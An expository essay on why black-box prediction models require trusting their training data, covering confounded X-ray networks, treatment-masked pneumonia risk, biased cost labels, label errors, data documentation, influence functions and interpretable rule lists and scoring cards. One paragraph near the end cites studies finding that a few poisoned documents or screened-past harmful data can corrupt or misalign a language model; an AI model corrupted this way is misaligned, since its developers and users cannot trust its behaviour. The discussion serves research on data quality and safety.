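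Even when a doctor cannot check a model's reasoning, they can sometimes check its answer. If the model reports a fracture, a radiologist can look for it on the X-ray. Predictions about the future are much harder to check. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not learn what that person would have done if released. The argument is therefore strongest when the decision prevents anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right.

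The record also does not have to come from the seller. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to interact with the black box is both necessary and sufficient. A hospital that can run a model on its own past patients can compile a new record, while a defendant who sees one COMPAS score has no way to do so.

The phrase "equations and database" also omits some of what trust depends on. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes several places where trust can break down. The mathematical problem may not capture the real goal, the algorithm may not solve that problem, and the code may not carry out the algorithm. In the FICO data, for example, a borrower who fell 90 days behind and then paid in full counts as a default, although the lender may have lost little. Even with sound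 equations and correct records, the model would predict something slightly different from what the lender cares about.

In slides for the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin says that people who use a black box also assume that someone has entered the case correctly. She estimates elsewhere that if people make typing errors in 1% of the more than 130 answers behind COMPAS, over half of all questionnaires contain at least one error. For 130 answers with independent errors, the figure is 73%. For the violent-crime score, which uses at most 26 of the answers, it is no more than 23%. Both figures depend on the assumed 1% error rate.

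### Does one have to trust all of it?

"The entire database" is too strong if taken literally, because a few random errors would barely change the model. Suppose 450 of 1,000 past borrowers with two late payments defaulted. If clerks recorded the wrong outcome for ten of the thousand at random, the recorded default rate would change by at most one percentage point. Errors that all skew the data in the same direction do more harm. If one branch never recorded late payments, some of its worst borrowers would appear to have clean histories, and the model would underestimate how much a clean history lowers the risk of default at every branch.

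The phrase is reasonable because users of a black box cannot tell which parts of the database matter for their case. Any column might have influenced the prediction, alone or in combination with others. A readable model also comes from data, but its users can see which columns it uses. Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrest uses only age, sex and prior offences, so an auditor checking its inputs has three columns to examine.

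A readable model can also expose mistakes in the data. Rudin came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using accounting records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but reading the models and then correcting the data led to much larger gains. In Quanta Magazine's *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand* (2023), Rudin recalls how a strange term about "neutral cables" in one model revealed a flaw in the power company's database.

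People can also correct a readable model for facts that its makers didn't know. The Duke team, writing during the pandemic, pointed out that a missed payment means something different after an economic shock. In the invented logistic regression for the bank, each late payment adds 0.9 to z. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's two late payments happened during a lockdown can subtract 1.8 from z, which lowers the predicted risk from 45% to 12%. The officer could get a similar answer from a black box by re-entering the applicant with no late payments. A readable model has a larger advantage when the fact isn't among the features. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see that the crime's seriousness is missing and could consider it separately without counting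 it twice, although the formula wouldn't show how much weight to give it.

Reading a model does not reveal everything that is wrong with its data. The Duke model doesn't show which homeowners the screening rule left out. The external risk estimate appears, from its name, to be a score that someone else calculated, so a reader can see how many points it earns but not where it came from. The model's constraints can also hide errors in the data. Suppose a coding error made people with long credit histories look riskier. An unconstrained model would show a suspicious upward slope, but the Duke model, which cannot slope upwards there, would show a flat line, and a reader might conclude that the length of the history doesn't matter.

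### Does a fresh test break the chain?

A model's record depends less on its training database than the argument suggests. The error bound for the bank's model used only the number of test loans and the errors on them. If a hospital tests a model on its own patients, with diagnoses confirmed by its doctors, the error rate is informative even if the training database was full of mistakes.

So Rudin and Radin's conclusion does not follow when good independent test data exist. The hospital still has to trust a database, but this is now the test database, which can be far smaller and which the hospital chooses and can inspect. It also has to assume that future patients will resemble those in the test. The FICO test data were not independent, because all ten test parts came from the same table as the training rows. Any fault common to the whole table would affect both.

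Test data can also make a model seem better than it is. Rudin told Gulan, a media outlet, about a model that had seemed nearly perfect at predicting whether an embryo would implant, until it turned out that the data included many "easy" cases that didn't need AI. Suppose a model is right on 99% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%, but doctors would want its help only with the hard cases. Rudin concludes that people need interpretable models because these "allow independent verification". In this example, however, anyone with the test results could expose the problem by calculating separate error rates for easy and hard cases, without reading the model.

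A good record also doesn't explain failures. If a model has an error rate of 10%, a hospital can expect about one wrong prediction in ten, but when one occurs, the hospital can't tell from the rate whether the cause was a mistyped input, a gap in the training data or a fault in the formula. Adding an explanation afterwards does not necessarily help. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites Rudin and Radin's essay for the worry that explanations lend a black box "unnecessary authority", because they can make people more confident without giving them any way to check the data.

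### BreezoMeter and the California fires

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed users air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary machine-learning model. According to Rudin and Carlson, Google had replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's index with this model. The model rated the air "good" and ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin believes that the agency's free and thoroughly tested index would have given a reliable result.

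People noticed this error without any access to the model, because they could compare its output with other ratings and with the ash, but they could not diagnose it. The training data may have contained too few days of heavy smoke, which would be a distribution shift. Readings from nearby sensors may have been missing or late, the formula may have been wrong, or the code may have had a bug. Each problem calls for a different repair, and the cause also affects when people can use the model again. If a sensor reading was late, the model might be safe to use within hours, but if it had never learned from heavy smoke, people should ignore it whenever there is a fire nearby.

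Rudin writes that "we will never find out" how the model went so wrong, which is true of outsiders, though BreezoMeter's own engineers may well have found out. Secrecy kept everyone else from finding out, whether or not the model was also too complicated to follow. Publishing the formula might not have been enough. To find a late sensor reading, investigators would need access to the inputs the model received that day, which Creel calls run transparency. Rudin's complaint about incentives applies whatever the cause was, because the company that sells such predictions does not necessarily suffer when one is wrong. In this case, the people breathing the smoke could not check the data behind the rating.

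## What can be wrong with a training database, and who can check it?

Someone with full access to BreezoMeter's data would still have needed to know what to look for. Mistyped entries are the most obvious fault, but some of the best-documented failures came from databases whose individual records were mostly correct.

### Which hospital took the picture?

Confounding occurs when a pattern predicts the outcome only because of how the data arose. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for it in neural networks that read chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. According to labels derived from the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against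 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure can be so much higher because knowing which system an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and knowing the systems is then enough to rank the pair correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same system, and a guess is right half the time. Ranking X-rays by hospital system alone should therefore give an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

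Neural networks can easily tell the hospitals apart. One that the team trained to do this identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH's test X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens vary by hospital, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

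That result shows only that the information was available. To get better evidence that the pneumonia networks used it, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They varied each system's share of the pneumonia cases but kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
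| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the hospital systems it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because that system had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. With the natural mix of cases, the combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below the advertised 0.931 but no worse than networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756). The clearest harm in that case was that a hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would have got something much less accurate.

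Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told the two departments' X-rays apart in all 6,254 test cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

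Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detection networks on data with an extreme form of this fault. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative cases came from NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive cases from negative ones. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

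To find out what the networks relied on, the team swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None produced as large a fall, and only a handful produced as large a rise. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because the positive X-rays in the training data tended to show them there.

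A simpler model, logistic regression on ready-made image features, lost about as much performance when tested on data from Spain, which suggests that the problem lay in the data rather than in the complexity of the network. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is partly an inference, because it adds to the measured loss an unmeasured share from shortcuts that would also work in Spain, such as the patient's position. Even a test in another country can miss such shortcuts, if they exist.

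Fixing this mostly means collecting the data differently. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from would then help much less in predicting the diagnosis, although differences between wards could remain.

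### When treatment hides the risk

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project used logistic regression anyway because of what researchers had learned from a less accurate model.

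That model was a set of readable rules, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that hospitals usually admitted those with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

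We can see why this is dangerous with some invented numbers. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but only 50 would die with intensive care. The database records only the 50 deaths among these patients, so a model predicts a risk of 5%, below the average of about 11% for all patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home asthmatic patients whose risk with ordinary care is 20%.

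Independent test data can make up for many faults in a training database, but not for this one. New asthmatic patients would also receive intensive care, and about 5% of them would die, as predicted. The same would happen at any other hospital that treated asthma in this way. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

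Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so people can plot and read each feature's effect. They also included ten interactions between pairs of features, each shown as a coloured map. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care.

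The odd shape of the heart rate curve exposed a different problem. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated that range as normal and entered it as 0, along with the missing measurements, so 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. If the model had been a neural network trained on the same data, nobody would have seen this curve.

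An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The project could also have repaired its neural networks, for example by removing asthma from the features, but it rejected them because nobody knew what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received special care, a network might have recommended sending them home.

Even when a model is readable, experts can miss its errors. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, but a misleading pattern in an obscure blood test might have looked plausible to them. Correcting the asthma term is also partly guesswork, because the database contains few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care and so can't show how high the redrawn term should be. If the expert deletes the term instead, related features such as wheezing may still carry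 some of the effect.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. Doctors deciding on a patient's care need to know what would happen without that care.

### Predicting the wrong thing

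A database can also be accurate and complete but use the wrong column as its label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year. The model is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicts the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

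The researchers obtained the risk scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

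The model's cost predictions were close to unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Likely reasons include poverty, distance from clinics, and distrust or discrimination in the health system. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the model did not use race as a feature.

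Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They measured need by the number of chronic illnesses, and other measures would change the 46.5% figure somewhat.

The team then trained three models in the same way but with different labels, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost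 model.

A readable formula would not have removed this bias, because none of its weights was wrong. A reader who learned that the label was cost might have suspected the problem, but measuring it required diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers point out that outsiders usually lack a commercial model's training data and objective, so they can "only guess" why it treats groups differently.

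Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw the scores of patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% with random choice among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been chosen.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could have run this check at any time, but it needed a reason to compare its predictions with illness rather than cost.

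### Wrong labels

Even when people choose the right outcome to predict, they may record it wrongly. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used collections of images, text and audio for such errors. For each collection, they trained a model and flagged the examples where its predictions disagreed most with the recorded label. They then showed flagged examples to five online workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

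The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten collections were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of the 50,000 test labels were wrong. These are minimum figures because the workers looked only at examples that the models had flagged.

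A label can be counted as an error for several reasons. Most workers agreed on a different label for only about half of the ImageNet errors. For the rest, they thought that both labels applied or that neither did, or they reached no majority. An error count therefore depends partly on whether each picture has one right answer.

Northcutt and colleagues concentrated on test sets, where wrong labels distort measured accuracy. A model that identified every ImageNet photograph correctly would be marked wrong on almost 6% of them. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients to avoid relying on the seller's training database therefore needs to make sure its own labels are right.

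Label errors can also make the wrong model look best. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the ImageNet models the team compared. But larger models reproduced the labellers' systematic mistakes more often, so they scored well against the original labels and badly against the corrected ones. If the share of mislabelled photographs had been six percentage points higher, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but someone with only the original labels would still have chosen ResNet-50.

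The ten collections contain no court records or X-rays, so the 3.3% does not carry over directly to those fields, but medical labels can have similar problems. Zech and colleagues had people label 405 of Mount Sinai's radiology reports, then trained a program on them to label the rest. The program counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. Some of the large difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients.

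### Errors about the person being judged

A sound model built from a sound database still gives a wrong answer if someone enters the new case incorrectly. COMPAS is the usual example. The estimate that 73% of its questionnaires contain an error assumes that 1% of answers are wrong. If only 0.1% were wrong, the figure would be about 12%.

Many errors would make little or no difference to the score, but others could move a person into a higher risk group. Rudin writes that typing errors have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions, and calls this a form of procedural unfairness, because two people with identical histories can receive different decisions by chance. If the test forms contained the usual number of typing errors, the measured accuracy already accounts for them, but a good test result doesn't help a defendant whose own form has one.

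Staff can also use the wrong score. According to Rudin and colleagues, officials in Broward County, Florida, made pretrial release decisions with a COMPAS score designed for parole. Anyone who compared the form with the decision could have noticed this, but studying the formula would not have revealed it.

The person being judged is often best placed to find such errors, since a defendant can check the number of earlier arrests without understanding the model. But the defendant has to see the inputs and know which of them count. Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS score at sentencing, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed it because judges could decide how much weight to give the score. The court also required reports that contain a COMPAS score to carry a warning that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues quote the law professor Brandon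 Garrett's reply that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

American credit law gives people more help by granting borrowers the right to see their credit reports and dispute errors, even though the scoring formulas stay secret. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five consumers had an error that at least one credit bureau corrected after a dispute. So errors in personal records are common enough to be worth looking for, and ordinary people can find many of them.

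### What documentation can reveal

People outside the organisation that built a database usually depend on a description of it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions about why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it.

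A datasheet would have helped with some of the faults above. If it had stated that all the positive COVID-19 X-rays came from publications and websites and all the negative ones from NIH, a careful reader would have seen the danger immediately. For the health-care model, an accurate description of the label would have led readers to question it. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely publish details of the patients, hospitals and image processing behind their datasets.

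But makers can only document what they know. A datasheet for the pneumonia records could easily have omitted the special treatment of asthma, because the researchers only thought of it after they saw a strange rule. Zech and colleagues did not know about the inverted colours until they looked. Documentation also doesn't identify individual wrong labels, and an outsider who can't see the data can't confirm that a datasheet is accurate.

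Automated checks can find some problems in a training database that nobody documented. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one medically irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate a dataset's positive cases from its negative ones with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found that positive and negative cases differed in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled. They found neither difference in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

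One of those three came from BIMCV, a Spanish medical-image bank. DeGrave and colleagues had combined positive X-rays from BIMCV with negative ones from another Spanish collection, and found that networks trained on them also failed on X-rays from elsewhere. Checking a collection by itself is therefore not enough if someone later merges it with another. A detective also finds only the kind of shortcut it was built to find.

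*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large image collection and flags images for people to inspect. This is sensible because a radiologist can look through a few hundred X-rays but not 100,000. All such tools require access to the images, which hospitals often cannot share for privacy reasons.

### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

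Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples shaped a single prediction. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the change without retraining. Let θ be the model's weights after training, and suppose that training has made the average loss over n examples as small as possible. Giving example z slightly more importance, by an amount ε, moves the weights at the rate

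dθ/dε = − H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z changes as each weight changes. The matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. If it curves sharply, even small changes in the weights raise the loss on the other examples considerably, so z can move the weights only a little. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in the weights by the gradient of a prediction gives the estimated change in that prediction.

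A model with a single weight, θ, shows that this works. Suppose 450 of 1,000 past borrowers with two late payments defaulted, and θ is the predicted default rate. With the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the best value of θ is 0.45 and H is 1. For one of the defaulters, the gradient is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, so dθ/dε is 0.55. Removing that borrower should lower the prediction by 0.55/1,000, or 0.00055. Retraining without the borrower gives 449/999, which is about 0.00055 lower than 0.45.

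This calculation is harder for large neural networks because H has a row and a column for every weight. With a billion weights, H is too large to write down, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a clear minimum, but developers usually stop before that. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom write that existing estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing the data. Their method works backwards through the steps of the training run and comes close to the true effect in their tests, but only someone who can reproduce the run can use it.

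For language models, it is also unclear what people want to trace. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues used an influence method to search the training text of a model with 8 billion weights for the passages behind its factual answers. The most influential passages often didn't state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. A reader looking for the source of a fact may therefore need a different tool from an engineer looking for what caused the model's answer.

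OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets readers compare a language model's output with its training text. It searches trillions of words for passages that match the output word for word and returns them within seconds, which is possible because the institute publishes its models' training data. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the matching document caused the model to write them. Guide Labs took a different approach in 2026 with Steerling, a language model with attribution built into its design.

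Koh and Liang showed that people find wrong labels faster when they start with the examples that attribution ranks as most influential than when they check at random. But an influential example isn't necessarily faulty. For the asthma prediction, a perfect attribution method would return the records of asthmatic patients who survived. Those records are all correct, and someone would still have to ask why the patients survived.

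### What users of language models are told

Users of commercial language models can do almost none of this, because they have neither the weights nor the data. The company usually gives them a short description of the data. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (2025), for example, lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. The list gives only the kinds of sources, so a reader can't tell whether the model learned about a particular disease from medical journals or internet forums.

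The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI companies on what they disclose. In 2025 the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Companies give commercial and legal reasons for withholding this information. A detailed list of the data would help competitors and could help copyright holders sue.

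Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains that supplied the most text. California has required a high-level summary since January 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, that other technical documentation under the EU's AI Act goes to regulators rather than the public. A list of domains may help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but it would not reveal a wrong label or a confounded pattern.

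It would not reveal deliberate corruption either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that a small number of documents can corrupt even a large language model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that harmful training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An inspector reading a random sample of the training text would probably miss a few corrupted documents among billions, so even a developer with access to every document cannot be sure that its data are clean.

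## Is a black box needed for accuracy?

A bank or hospital would have good reason to accept an unreadable model if it predicted better than every readable one. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, thought that unreadable models usually did predict better. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he wrote that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

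Rudin calls it a myth that this conflict is unavoidable, and says that none of the high-stakes problems she has worked on needed a complete black box. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a reply to Breiman 25 years later, Rudin (2025) argues that he compared complex models with the wrong simple ones. His simple models were linear formulas and decision trees built by CART, an algorithm he helped publish in 1984. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, and modern computers can search for good ones.

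Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection in a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He wrote that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. One of them, which he called the Fat Scorecard, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

### Searching for the best short model

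The classical algorithm for growing a decision tree chooses splits one at a time and never revises them. Suppose an application is fraudulent exactly when one of two yes-or-no facts is true but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either fact alone leaves each branch half fraudulent, so neither split improves the predictions, although a tree that uses both facts is always right. Rudin writes that such step-by-step methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

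The alternative is to score whole models and look for the one with the lowest total:

total = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

The size can be the number of rules in a list or of end points in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ = 0.01, another rule is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 33% of cases, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule that lowers the error to 32.5% raises the total to 0.365, so the search rejects it. If the rule instead lowers the error to 31.5%, the total falls to 0.355 and the search keeps it.

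There are far too many possible rule lists to try them all. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Rudin developed with colleagues, skips most of them by proving that they cannot be the best. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides it, so later rules cannot correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the best list found so far has a total of 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all cases. Every list that begins with those two rules then has a total of at least 0.37, so CORELS can discard all of them at once.

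The search ends with a proof that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower total on the training data. This does not guarantee good predictions for new cases, but if the list predicts poorly, the problem is the form of the model or the data, not the search.

### Three rules against COMPAS

On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrest within two years:

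| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | arrest |
| More than three prior offences | arrest |
| Anyone else | no arrest |

Rudin and colleagues give slightly narrower age bands in another paper. The list is easy to criticise. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has a clean record, and a judge who reads that rule can decide to ignore it.

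According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward data. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the article equivant responded to, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a logistic regression using only age and the number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time.

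So in Broward County, using COMPAS's secret formula brought no measurable gain in accuracy. The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity, because COMPAS seems to be a fairly simple model. Rudin cites two other studies that address complexity. In them, readable models predicted recidivism about as well as standard machine-learning methods did, across many definitions of recidivism and types of crime.

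### A card that people can add up

Doctors have long used scoring cards, on which a patient gets a few points for each risk factor. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, builds such cards from data. This one predicts the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
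| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 23-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for age. The total is three points, which means a risk of 88.1%. If the other two arrests belong to somebody else with the same name, the correct total is two points and the risk is 73.1%. The person can find this error and work out its effect without a computer.

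RiskSLIM minimises the loss used in logistic regression plus a penalty of λ for every item on the card, and each item's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights would be simpler, but can ruin the model. For example, three features with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score. With 20 candidate features there are 21²⁰ possible cards, or about 3 × 10²⁶. RiskSLIM can still find the best card, or one close to it, within minutes when the number of features is moderate. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding items by hand before the algorithm helped to finish the job.

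Scoring cards are much older than machine learning, and even a short one can be bad. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a card for predicting parole violations that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

### Curves instead of weights

Many effects are neither straight lines nor single steps. In a linear formula, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, whereas the risk of a new arrest falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow that shape, because it replaces each weight with a curve:

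z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The explainable boosting machine, which researchers at Microsoft developed, builds these curves from boosted trees. Each tree tests only one feature. The algorithm goes through the features in turn, adds a small correction for each, and repeats this thousands of times. If one tree adds 0.3 to z for anyone with at least one late payment, and another adds 0.2 for anyone with at least three, then together they add nothing for no late payments, 0.3 for one or two, and 0.5 for three or more. A thousand trees that test the same feature still add up to one curve. The trees in an ordinary boosted model mix several features, so they don't add up to one curve per feature.

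The algorithm then adds the most useful pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model this way, and it had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression. A doctor could check any one of the model's curves and maps but could not keep them all in mind. The model also could not represent an interaction among three features.

### Why a simple model might exist

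Rudin now argues against the Occam dilemma with an idea from Breiman himself. Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models may have nearly the lowest error. Breiman took this as a warning to statisticians who treated one well-fitting model as a true picture of nature.

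The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a class of models F, an average loss L on the training data, and a tolerance θ, it is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model misclassifies 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies 21% or less.

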